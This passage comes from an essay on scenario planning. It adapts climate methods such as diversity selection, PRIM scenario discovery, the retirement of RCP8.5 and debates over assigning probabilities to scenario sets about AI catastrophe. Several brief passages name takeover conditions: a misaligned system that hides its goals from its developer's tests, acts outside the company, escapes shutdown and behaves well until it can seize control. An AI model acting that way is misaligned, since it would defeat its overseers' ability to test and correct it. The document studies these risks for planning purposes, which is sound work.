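| B | sharp | adequate | several | people using AI deliberately | no |

Set B has no scenario in which harm comes from no single actor, so it misses both the production web and gradual disempowerment. Selecting by distance alone can always leave out a value in this way. Tietje (2005), in *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, developed a distance measure for whole sets while looking for better ways to pick a few consistent scenarios. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, object that maximising distance may drop values that the participants considered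 relevant and plausible. They look for the smallest set that includes every value at least once. Among equally small sets, they prefer the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible. They used this method to build scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. In the running example, such a set needs at least three scenarios because the source of harm has three values, and Set A includes every value with three.

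Measuring diversity can also expose weaknesses in a finished set. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) describes two common ones: every scenario stays close to business as usual, or the set mixes cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. It applies its diversity measure to the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios and finds that a more varied set was possible. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) measures six major global sets and finds that they do relatively well. It also finds a trade-off, because covering more possibilities can mean including scenarios that partly repeat one another.

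Counting differences treats every variable as equally important, which is rarely true for a given decision. A foundation that funds alignment research cares a great deal about the one difference between the production web and gradual disempowerment, but may care much less whether a takeover begins with one developer or several. The planner can give important variables more weight, but then has to justify the weights.

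The count also depends on how the planner divides the world into variables. If the example recorded both the number of leading developers and the number of countries they come from, much the same difference would count twice. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) warn in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* that favouring unusual scenarios in climate work can give too much influence to those with barely realistic technologies. Planners should therefore discard the incoherent combinations before measuring distances between scenarios.

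### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, starts with a proposed plan. Analysts run the plan through many simulated futures, find where it fails, and then revise it or compare it with another. They want a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best for the future they think most likely. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes the conditions that call for this approach as "deep uncertainty". Under deep uncertainty, experts dispute how the system works, nobody knows the key probabilities, and the people affected disagree about which outcomes matter most.

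Scenario discovery is the part of this process that finds and describes the failures. An analyst runs a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, varying all the uncertain inputs, then chooses a threshold, such as a maximum acceptable cost, and marks every run that crosses it as a failure. An algorithm then searches for a short description of the conditions that the failures have in common, and that description becomes the scenario. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) explains that someone who knows which conditions lead to an unacceptable outcome can hedge against them.

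The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It begins with all the runs and removes a thin slice from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this many times, then checks whether putting any slices back would improve the result. The method is "patient" because each slice is small. The result is a "box", a list of ranges for a few inputs, such as "growth below 2% and fuel prices above $100".

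Two numbers measure how good a box is. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures, and the box contains 180 of those futures, including 144 failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, here 144 out of 200, or 72%. *Density* is the share of futures inside the box that are failures, here 144 out of 180, or 80%.

Improving one number usually worsens the other. The next table adds a tighter box and a looser one for the same 200 failures.

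| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 100 | 95 | 47.5% | 95% |
| Middle | 180 | 144 | 72% | 80% |
| Loose | 300 | 180 | 90% | 60% |

The tight box gives a clear warning but misses more than half of the failures. The loose box misses only 20 failures, but the plan works in 120 of its 300 futures. When the failure would be a catastrophe, planners should usually accept these false alarms, unless the hedge is so expensive that using it needlessly would do serious harm. They should also consider how easy the box is to understand, since a description with eight conditions is hard to remember or explain.

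A density of 80% means that the plan failed in 80% of the simulated runs that met those conditions, not that it has an 80% chance of failing under them. The analyst chose which values to run, so testing more futures with low fuel prices, for instance, could change the density even though the actual chance of failure stayed the same.

### An example from renewable energy

Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert applied scenario discovery in 2010 to a proposed renewable energy requirement in the United States, looking for the conditions that would make it very expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a modelling package, repeats the analysis on their data. Of 882 simulated futures, 89 were cases of interest, meaning very high costs. PRIM offered a series of boxes, including these:

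| Conditions in the box | High-cost futures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 of 45 | 51% | 100% |
| 4 | 67 of 87 | 75% | 77% |
| 3 | 68 of 95 | 76% | 72% |

The tutorial selects the box with three conditions: a limited supply of biomass, a high price for additional biomass, and consumers who barely cut their energy use when prices rise. The fourth condition, the cost of turning plant fibre into fuel, was not statistically significant, and dropping it simplified the story while lowering density by only five points. When the tutorial repeated the search on ten random resamples of the data, the other three conditions appeared every time.

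The final box leaves out 21 of the 89 high-cost futures, nearly a quarter. The tutorial searched the remaining runs for a second box, but none met its criteria. A planner worried about catastrophe shouldn't ignore such futures just because they have no simple description, and 21 runs are few enough to read individually.

Planners can also combine the two approaches. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method for selecting a few scenarios that expose a policy's weaknesses and differ from one another. This guards against choosing several scenarios in which a plan fails for the same reason.

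### What an AI application would need

Above all, scenario discovery needs a model that analysts can run thousands of times. For AI catastrophe, the inputs might include the speed of progress, the number of developers, spending on safety and the time governments take to respond to an accident. The model would have to calculate how a given plan changes the outcome, and the analyst would have to define failure precisely enough for a computer to check.

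Models based on computing power forecast when AI might reach a certain level, but a date alone doesn't show whether a licensing scheme would prevent a disaster. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that chance. They also recommend independent stress-testing of the models based on computing power, because those models increasingly shape expectations and investment.

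A simple simulation of competing developers would be easy to build and could run thousands of times in minutes, but its equations would be guesses. Energy modellers can check theirs against decades of data on prices and consumption, whereas no one has data on AI catastrophes. Scenario discovery would accurately describe when a plan fails in the model, which may not match when it would fail in reality. A result would deserve more trust if several models with different equations produced similar boxes.

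Boxes also fit some AI questions poorly. A plan might fail whenever capabilities grow faster than safety research, whether both are fast or slow. No pair of separate ranges for the two speeds describes that condition well. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries, but it did no better than PRIM and another standard method. An easier remedy is to calculate the gap between the two speeds and give it to PRIM as an extra input.

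A working group without a model can do a small version by hand. Suppose a foundation plans to pay for voluntary safety testing at leading AI companies, and the group judges this plan against each of the 30 combinations. The group decides that the plan fails in 15 of them. It fails after any sharp capability gain, because the testers run out of time, and wherever several developers compete without binding limits, because some of them refuse to take part. The description "no binding limits" contains 20 combinations, including all 15 failures, so its coverage is 100% and its density is 75%. The description "sharp capability gain" contains ten combinations, all of them failures, so its coverage is 67% and its density is 100%.

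A conclusion that the foundation should support binding limits as well as testing would depend partly on a contestable choice in the running example, which left out the ten combinations of a sharp gain with binding limits. Restoring them adds ten failures and lowers the coverage of "no binding limits" from 100% to 60%. Because an early exclusion can greatly change the description of a plan's weaknesses several steps later, the planner should repeat the search with doubtful exclusions reversed.

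Sarma and colleagues offer a less formal test for choosing scenarios. They advise planners to focus on those that are plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation, especially where little exists. They add that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is sensible advice for making a short list, but to follow it planners need to know already where their preparations are weak, which the simulations should reveal.

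### How a whole set can share a blind spot

Both approaches work only on factors that vary. An assumption shared by every scenario adds nothing to the distance between any two of them, and scenario discovery can't link a failure to an input that the model holds fixed.

Climate research has a well-studied example. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC collected emissions scenarios through open calls that lasted 22 months, according to IIASA, which hosts the database. Modellers submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, according to Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026). Nearly 1,700 passed a check that they included the basic indicators and matched historical data. The IPCC set no limit on how many could come from one model. CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, reports that two thirds of the scenarios came from four models, although modellers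 submitted results from more than 50.

The database therefore records what modellers chose to submit, not a sample of possible futures. Nappo argues that its averages and ranges can't be read as probabilities. If most scenarios rely on some technology, that may be because one team submitted many versions of the same idea. Sognnæs and Peters (2025) found in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* that the model with the most scenarios considerably influenced several of the IPCC's key findings, including how far emissions fall by 2030.

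The scenarios also assume similar societies. About 90% use SSP2, the "middle of the road" storyline. Nappo suggests this is because modellers consider SSP2 the most plausible storyline, and because their models reach low warming more easily in it than in a world of regional conflict. Runs that don't reach low warming are less likely to enter the database. The second reason is more worrying, because it means the database underrepresents the societies in which climate policy is most likely to fail. A government preparing for a divided world will find little evidence in the database about whether its strategy would still work.

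To reduce the effect of repetition, Beath and colleagues gave less weight to scenarios that closely resemble others in the database. Among scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, this moved the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088, but hardly changed the median year for net-zero carbon dioxide emissions. As Beath and colleagues acknowledge, reweighting cannot add scenarios that nobody modelled. Newer collections still have this problem. *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scenarios continue to rely on storylines close to SSP1 and SSP2.

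Designing a set deliberately doesn't remove every shared assumption. The seven scenarios by Van Vuuren and colleagues for the latest round of climate modelling, CMIP7, range from high emissions to very low ones. But four of the seven use SSP2 and none uses SSP4, the storyline of deep inequality. All five scenarios with deep emission cuts also rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air, by growing forests or with industrial methods. Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that total removals by 2150 range from 655 billion tonnes in the very-low scenario to 2,360 billion in the low-to-negative one. The larger figure equals about 60 years of today's emissions.

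Some of this reliance follows from physics. Warming from carbon dioxide lasts for millennia, so lowering temperatures again requires removing some of the gas from the atmosphere. It is far less certain that people can do this on the scale the scenarios assume. Many of the industrial methods are at an early stage, and Hausfather expects the cost to reach trillions of dollars. The low-to-negative scenario alone stores about 1,750 billion tonnes underground, more than the prudent limit of 1,460 billion estimated in one study. If large-scale removal proves impossible, all five scenarios will be wrong, so a policy that passed a test in each of them would still rest on a doubtful assumption they share.

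### Which assumptions AI sets may share

Some assumptions shared across AI scenarios involve a variable already on the planner's list. For example, all five published stories lack binding limits. A planner can find these assumptions by looking for values of each variable that no scenario uses.

Assumptions that nobody has made into a variable are harder to find. One may be that people can tell whether an AI system is safe. The shared safety standards in GO-Science's "Augmented Growth" scenario would prevent little harm if dangerous systems could pass the tests. Another scenario in the set, "Take-Off", includes a system that hides its goals, but "Augmented Growth" still needs testing to work. Good outcomes in AI scenarios might depend on reliable testing in the way that good outcomes in climate scenarios depend on carbon removal, and both techniques are unproven.

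Forecasts made by different methods may also rely on the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they treat this agreement between independent methods as strengthening the evidence. But they also say that AI forecasting draws on a narrow range of methods and disciplines. If survey respondents and traders follow the same benchmark results and read about the same models, some of the agreement comes from counting the same evidence more than once. A scenario set that takes its dates from all three sources therefore isn't necessarily more reliable than one that uses a single source.

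Sarma and colleagues recommend involving econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, who might question what AI specialists take for granted. A planner could ask them to list every assumption the chosen scenarios share, then check whether the preferred plan would still work if each one were false. If it wouldn't, the set needs a scenario in which that assumption fails. The new scenario can replace a near duplicate to keep the set the same length.

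## Deciding how extreme the worst case should be

Anyone building a scenario set has to decide how severe to make its worst case. If it is too mild, planners overlook dangers that could occur, and if it is too extreme, readers may dismiss the set or treat the extreme as the future to expect. Many climate researchers came to treat RCP8.5, the highest of the four Representative Concentration Pathways, as the expected future, and the argument over it continued even after new scenarios replaced it in 2026.

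### How a high-end pathway became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 began as a stopgap. The IPCC's next report was due in 2013, and climate modellers needed emissions data by 2010, too soon for anyone to write new storylines. Researchers therefore took four scenarios from the existing literature (Hausfather, 2019, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*), choosing ones that covered the published range and were far enough apart for climate models to give clearly different results.

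In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) built the highest of the climate pathways by updating a version of A2, the SRES storyline of self-reliant regions. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. To reach that level, they assumed a population of 12 billion by 2100, slow income growth and little progress in clean technology. In the scenario, energy efficiency improves by 0.5% a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. Energy demand nearly triples, coal use grows almost tenfold, and people turn coal into liquid fuel as conventional oil runs short.

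RCP8.5 was more extreme than about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design the RCPs, told Hausfather that emissions get that high only if several things happen together, such as fast population growth and heavy use of coal, while many different combinations can lead to a middling level.

The misleading label came from the paper by Riahi and colleagues, which called RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They meant that it was towards the high end of the business-as-usual range, and Riahi later said he wished he had been clearer. The misreading was easy to make because RCP8.5 was the only one of the set's four scenarios without climate policy, so anyone who wanted to show a world without such policy had nothing else to use. Hundreds of papers went on to call it business as usual.

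The RCP planners had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three. Each pathway came from a different model with its own assumptions about society and technology, so climate policy alone doesn't explain the gap between RCP8.5 and a lower pathway.

### The case against RCP8.5 and the case for it

In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) challenged RCP8.5's assumptions about coal. Energy models commonly treat coal as a "backstop", a fuel plentiful enough to fill any gap left by the others. If so, higher prices should make more of it worth mining. But the companion paper, *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, reports that over three decades the price of coal doubled while estimates of recoverable reserves fell by two thirds. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that a future with as much coal as RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely",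 and that researchers shouldn't use it as a benchmark for policy.

In *Emissions*, a comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected mainly to how people used the pathway. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines make for better policy. According to Scientific American, they were also concerned that an exaggerated baseline makes climate targets look less achievable than they are. In *BAU wow wow*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought that this alone would not be a very substantive change. Researchers would still have to decide what range of futures to explore.

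Estimates of how likely RCP8.5 was varied widely. Energy experts in one exercise gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it at 35%.

The best-known defence of RCP8.5 came from Schwalm and colleagues in 2020. According to the summary by TABLE, a university network that covers debates about food systems, they added up all the carbon dioxide people had emitted since 2005 and found that, of the four RCPs, RCP8.5 came closest to the total for 2020. They also argued that RCP8.5 matched current and stated policies well up to 2050.

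A running total that starts in 2005 is slow to reflect a change of direction, though, because it still includes the years of fast growth. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) write in *Factcheck* that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. A match up to 2050 also can't resolve the objection about coal, which is about how much people would burn by the end of the century.

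The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by "business as usual". PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from a Canadian climate research centre, takes it to mean current policies without significant further emissions cuts. Riahi and colleagues had used the phrase for a world with no climate policy. The two meanings diverged as governments adopted climate policies.

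High pathways are also useful for research, however unlikely they are. Strong warming stands out from natural variation in the weather, so scientists can detect its effects more easily. The climate could also reach the same heating with lower emissions, for example if thawing tundra released a lot of methane, so the heating can be more likely than the high emissions themselves. Van Vuuren argued in 2019 that heating of around 8.5 watts was not implausible for this reason, even though he thought the emissions in RCP8.5 had become less likely.

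### What replaced it

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues described new scenarios for climate models that leave out such high emissions. They call emissions that high implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly.

"Plausible" here means having a non-negligible likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that this judgement is subjective and changes over time. Plausibility is different from internal consistency, which requires only that the parts of a scenario don't contradict one another. Schweizer found that very carbon-intensive worlds were perfectly consistent, and they still are, but the evidence that the world would go that way has changed.

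All seven scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change would do to society, so they are plausible only if no such damage occurs. This artificial assumption matters most at the top of the range, where the damage would be greatest.

The scenario at that end is called High, with emissions "as high as plausible". To build it, modellers had to push at least one cause of emissions to the edge of what they thought could happen, so Van Vuuren and colleagues expect people to judge it less likely than the scenarios in the middle. In their account, voters might turn against wind farms or fear for jobs in fossil fuel industries, and governments would then roll back their policies. Renewables might also stop getting cheaper because materials ran short. They list questions that researchers should use High to answer, such as whether warming could push parts of the climate past tipping points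 and how far known ways of adapting would still work.

The old no-policy baseline has gone, and the Medium scenario of current policies is now the benchmark.

Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The highest old scenario he used was SSP5-8.5, which replaced RCP8.5 in 2017. It reaches the same heating as RCP8.5 but assumes a rich world with a small population instead of a poor and crowded one. Of the five SSPs, only SSP5 could produce emissions that high.

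| | SSP5-8.5 | High |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | None | Governments roll back existing policies |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | 126 billion tonnes a year | 55 billion tonnes a year |
| Total emissions, 2024–2100 | About 7,600 billion tonnes | About 3,820 billion tonnes |
| Warming in 2100 (central estimate) | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

The top scenarios in the three previous rounds of climate modelling all produced between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming, so this is the first time in four rounds that the top scenario's warming has fallen.

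Hausfather puts the gap between warming under SSP5-8.5 and under current policies at roughly 1.7°C. He attributes about 0.7°C of that to progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to correcting a misunderstanding, because SSP5-8.5 was never a particularly likely baseline. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) gives the figures behind the 0.7°C. The no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's database average about 3.5°C of warming in 2100, compared with about 2.8°C under current policies.

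They concede that nobody can know what would have happened without the progress. The database may also understate the effect of that progress, because scenarios written after 2011 already include some of the fall in clean energy costs. Another group, Climate Action Tracker, lowered its estimate of warming under current policies from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026, which suggests a reduction nearer 1°C.

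### The dispute after the retirement

On 16 May 2026, Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither wrote RCP8.5 nor retired it, and that a scenario isn't a prediction. Both corrections are right, but the second is harder to convey because hundreds of papers have treated the scenario as the expected future.

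In Project 2025, a list of policies published in 2023, the Heritage Foundation proposed that the US Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5. The White House complained in an order of May 2025 that presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome was misleading. On that narrow point it agreed with Hausfather and Peters. Mislabelling a worst case had given opponents of climate policy an accurate criticism, which they could stretch into an attack on climate science as a whole.

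The scientists describe the retirement of RCP8.5 differently. Van Vuuren says that it was never a likely outcome. Chris Smith, who also helped design the new set, says that it was plausible in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible. These statements are compatible, because a future can be unlikely but still plausible.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised RCP8.5, also doubts its replacement, High. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026) accepts the amount of coal in High, which in 2100 is 1.5 times the 2025 level, but objects to the scenario's carbon intensity, the amount of carbon people emit per unit of energy. Carbon intensity has fallen by about 0.4% a year since 1900. In High it falls at that rate until 2050 and then undergoes what he calls "technological regression". His figures put it at about 0.465 tonnes per kilowatt-year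 in 2050 and 0.471 in 2100, so "stagnation" is a better word, but half a century of stagnation still needs explaining. The storyline gives reasons why clean technology might stall, but not why the change would come around 2050.

Pielke also complains that the designers released no formal analysis of plausibility. Such an analysis would have helped with the scenario's fossil fuel use as well. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that people in High burn considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves, but reply that the total is well below estimates of all the fossil fuel in the ground. Riahi and colleagues had defended RCP8.5 in much the same way, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi objected that such estimates are a poor guide to how much people will ever dig up. That objection is weaker for High, which uses far less coal than RCP8.5, but it still applies.

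Researchers also disagree about when the scenarios should end. Hausfather calculates that even the Medium scenario has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Pielke (2026) argues in *Fool Us Once* that ending in 2150 smuggles RCP8.5 back in, because total emissions in the High scenario by 2150 are almost the same as in RCP8.5 by 2100. He notes that emissions after 2100 follow simple rules instead of a model of the economy, so they don't represent plausible futures.

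Hausfather has good reason to look past 2100, since the world keeps warming for as long as carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero. But his one-in-four figure covers only uncertainty about how the climate responds, not the chance that emissions would follow that course for 125 years. A reader could easily mistake it for a forecast.

### Writing a worst case for AI

In the running example, the obvious worst case is single-system takeover. Its title should describe it as a worst case, because people will quote the scenario without the rest of the set. "High" does this better than "RCP8.5", which some readers mistook for a temperature. "Take-Off", GO-Science's name for its takeover scenario, doesn't show where the scenario lies in the range.

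A good title won't help much if the worst case is the only scenario of its kind. Researchers used RCP8.5 as the no-policy future because the set contained no other. Set B in the previous section has the same fault, since single-system takeover is its only scenario with inadequate alignment. Anyone studying what happens when alignment fails would have to use it, and might soon describe takeover by one system as the normal result. Set A is better here because it also contains the production web.

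The planner should also list everything that must be true for the worst case to happen. The five coded values cover only some of these conditions. The system also has to pass its developer's tests without revealing its goals and have some way to act outside the company, and people have to fail to switch it off in time. Critics can then dispute a particular condition, as Ritchie and Dowlatabadi did with coal, instead of arguing about whether the story feels realistic.

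The worst case is a poor baseline for judging a policy. Measured against the old top climate scenario, the world appears to have avoided 1.7°C of warming, more than twice the 0.7°C that Hausfather and his co-authors think is justified. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it judged a licensing scheme against single-system takeover, and might credit the scheme with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. It could also wrongly dismiss the scheme as worthless, because licensing might do nothing to stop a superintelligent system even though it would have kept a dangerous model away from terrorists. A fairer baseline is a scenario that keeps today's rules and makes middling assumptions about everything else.

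Finally, the planner should write down in advance what evidence would justify dropping the worst case. RCP8.5 had no such test, so its defenders could point to total emissions and its critics to recent ones. For an AI scenario set, the planner might commit to dropping the assumption of a single leading developer if at least three companies stay within six months of one another in capability for two years. The exact numbers matter less than agreeing on them before anyone knows which side they will favour.

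The mild end of the range also needs updating as evidence comes in. The new climate set no longer has a scenario that keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout, because emissions didn't fall in time, and the slowest of the OECD's AI trajectories is out of date too. A planner should also decide what evidence would make the worst case *more* severe.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Scientists estimate emissions every year, and those estimates eventually provided evidence against RCP8.5. There is no comparable yearly record for AI takeover, which either has happened or hasn't. That it hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about more capable systems, particularly if a misaligned system would behave well until it could take over.

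A test for retirement therefore has to apply to the conditions behind the worst case. Some of these can be observed, such as the number of leading developers or the speed of progress. Alignment, as an earlier section explained, is much harder to observe. If a planner found good evidence against the assumption of a single developer but none about whether the systems are aligned, the right response would be to keep the takeover scenario and rewrite it with several developers. Similarly, the top emissions scenario for climate has been dropped, but WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, from the programme that coordinates the climate models, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate may prove more sensitive than expected.

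Extreme scenarios are also less informative about AI than about climate. Climate researchers can often scale results from a very hot world down to a milder one, because the same physics applies to both. Defences against AI may not scale this way. A monitoring method that fails against a superintelligent system might work well against the systems of the next few years, and a planner who tested it only in the worst case would reject it.

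But the case for including an unlikely extreme is stronger for AI than for climate. Governments can respond to warming as it happens, however badly, and learn from the early damage. Humanity couldn't learn from its own extinction or an irreversible takeover, so any preparation has to happen beforehand. This is a good reason to keep such an outcome in the set even if most experts think it improbable, though not to present it as probable or to assume that every precaution against it is justified.

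### Leaving out a severe future because it sounds implausible

Planners who have learned from RCP8.5 could easily overcorrect. If extreme scenarios invite ridicule, a committee is safest leaving them out, and it can respectably justify doing so by calling them implausible.

The history of RCP8.5 is a reason to be wary of the word "plausible". The pathway became implausible partly because the cost of solar and wind power fell much faster than experts had expected. In 2008, a committee might well have considered a scenario with today's solar prices wishful thinking. Experts can underestimate bad developments as well as good ones. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the real future could lie outside their range.

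Specialists in AI risk disagree about what is plausible. In the 2020 survey of researchers, at least one respondent firmly believed in each of the five catastrophe stories, although most gave several of them little chance. A panel that voted to drop whatever the majority found far-fetched could discard the danger some of its members considered the most serious.

A better rule is to ask anyone who wants to exclude a severe scenario which of its conditions fails, and on what evidence. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi could answer that question. Someone who says only that a takeover sounds like science fiction hasn't answered it, and the scenario should stay in for now. Supporters of a scenario should in turn be able to explain how each condition could come about, as the designers of High mostly did.

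Severe scenarios that fail the test should go on a separate short list, with the reason each was excluded and the evidence that would bring it back. In the running example, the first entry would be a secret project that breaks a treaty and suddenly succeeds. It was excluded because a sharp gain seemed unlikely under binding limits. A new algorithm that needed far less computing power would justify putting it back, as would the discovery that a government was hiding a large data centre.

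## Whether and how to give scenarios probabilities

Readers of a scenario set usually want to know how likely each scenario is, especially the worst one. Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to give their scenarios probabilities.

### The dispute over the SRES scenarios

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) gave no probabilities for its 40 scenarios. The IPCC's *Scenarios*, part of its 2001 assessment, explains that nobody can rigorously assign probabilities to the assumptions behind a scenario, because nobody can predict the long-range future of societies. The SRES team called its six main scenarios "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

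Critics found this frustrating. Emissions in 2100 were 30 billion tonnes of carbon in A2 and 5.2 billion in B1, and a government might reasonably ask how likely emissions were to be above the first figure or below the second. It also could not tell whether the 40 scenarios covered 90% of the possibilities or nearly all of them.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that if experts gave no probabilities, users would invent their own. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises his argument as being that decision-makers would do this without the techniques that help experts control well-known biases. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall can't avoid judging likelihood, because giving every scenario equal weight is also a judgement about likelihood.

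Two members of the SRES team, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, whereas future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet, and history happens only once.

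As Schneider expected of users, many later studies assumed the probabilities they needed, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program. Some based them on counts of scenarios, and others treated every level of emissions in the range as equally likely.

Counting combinations makes a harm's probability depend on how finely the planner divides the values. In the running example, AI systems pursue their own goals in six of the 30 combinations, so counting gives that kind of harm a probability of 20%. If the planner splits "inadequate alignment" into two values, one for each of the technical causes that DeepMind's team distinguished, the list grows to 48 combinations, 12 of which involve AI systems pursuing their own goals. The probability rises to 25%, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

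Users will invent bad probabilities if experts give none, but experts may not be able to give good ones. One difficulty is that people react to forecasts, which can change the outcome. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider these reactions largely impossible to predict. *Global-Change Scenarios* gives this problem less weight, because a forecast could change global emissions only if it strongly influenced its readers and they strongly influenced emissions. An alarming scenario could also provoke a reaction without a probability. The problem is probably worse for AI, since a few companies and governments could change the outcome and some of them will read the forecasts.

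The claim that human choices have no probabilities would also rule out the probabilistic projections of population and economic growth that demographers and economists regularly publish, since both depend on human choices. When experts know less, they can give a wider range, although *Global-Change Scenarios* concedes that the range may become too wide to be useful.

Most scenario designers still decline to give probabilities, as the SRES team did. Van Vuuren and colleagues give none for the 2026 climate scenarios because recent attempts to do so rely on judgements that few other researchers share, and they leave the question to later research. The AI scenario sets by GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations don't give probabilities either. All three groups still made rough judgements of likelihood, since each left out futures it considered implausible.

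### One story or a class of stories

Christiano remarked that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely, and arithmetic supports this. If a story contains 20 details, and each has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the whole story has a 12% chance of being right. Real stories contain many more details, including dates and growth rates that nobody expects to be exactly right.

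A class of similar futures can have a substantial probability. *Global-Change Scenarios* calls such a class a "thick slice", which contains all the futures that resemble one scenario more than any other in the set. In a scenario that represents a thick slice, economic growth of 4% a year stands for high growth in general. Likewise, "single-system takeover" in the running example can stand for every future with its five values, regardless of the company that builds the system or the year.

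The classes need clear boundaries, such as an agreed threshold for a "sharp" capability gain. They also have to cover every possibility without overlapping, or their probabilities won't add up to 100%. The three scenarios in Set A, from the section on selection, match only three of the 30 combinations. Before giving these scenarios probabilities, a planner would have to assign each of the other 27 combinations to the scenario it most resembles or to a class called "other".

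*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity, and weakest when it is complex and has a large narrative part. SRES was hard to classify because its designers began with storylines, while most users wanted only the emissions figures. Most AI sets are narratives, which favours leaving probabilities out. But the report also finds that stating likelihoods is more valuable when a set has many different users, because most of them will never be able to question its designers.

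### How stories distort estimates

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how added detail affects the estimates of 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimates, published in 1983, were 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

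Describing an event in parts also raises estimates of its probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with *support theory*, which holds that people judge how likely an event is by how much evidence its description brings to mind. They asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

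People also give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". People gave that last category about 8% of the probability. When the researchers removed half of the named causes, its share should have risen to about 47% to cover them, but it rose only to 14%. The 2020 survey of AI researchers had a similar category for scenarios it didn't list, and the median of 20% for that category may therefore be too low.

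For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios about their own subjects, including whether Quebec would secede. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Experts who drew on many different ideas usually made better forecasts than those committed to one big idea, but the exercise distorted the first group's estimates more. Tetlock thought this was because they found it easier to imagine each possibility.

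A scenario exercise is supposed to make neglected futures easier to imagine, so it is hard to avoid somewhat inflating estimates of their probability. A working group can limit this by estimating the probabilities of broad classes of scenarios before anyone reads the narratives, then again afterwards. If an estimate has risen, the person who made it should be able to name a fact or argument that justifies the change.

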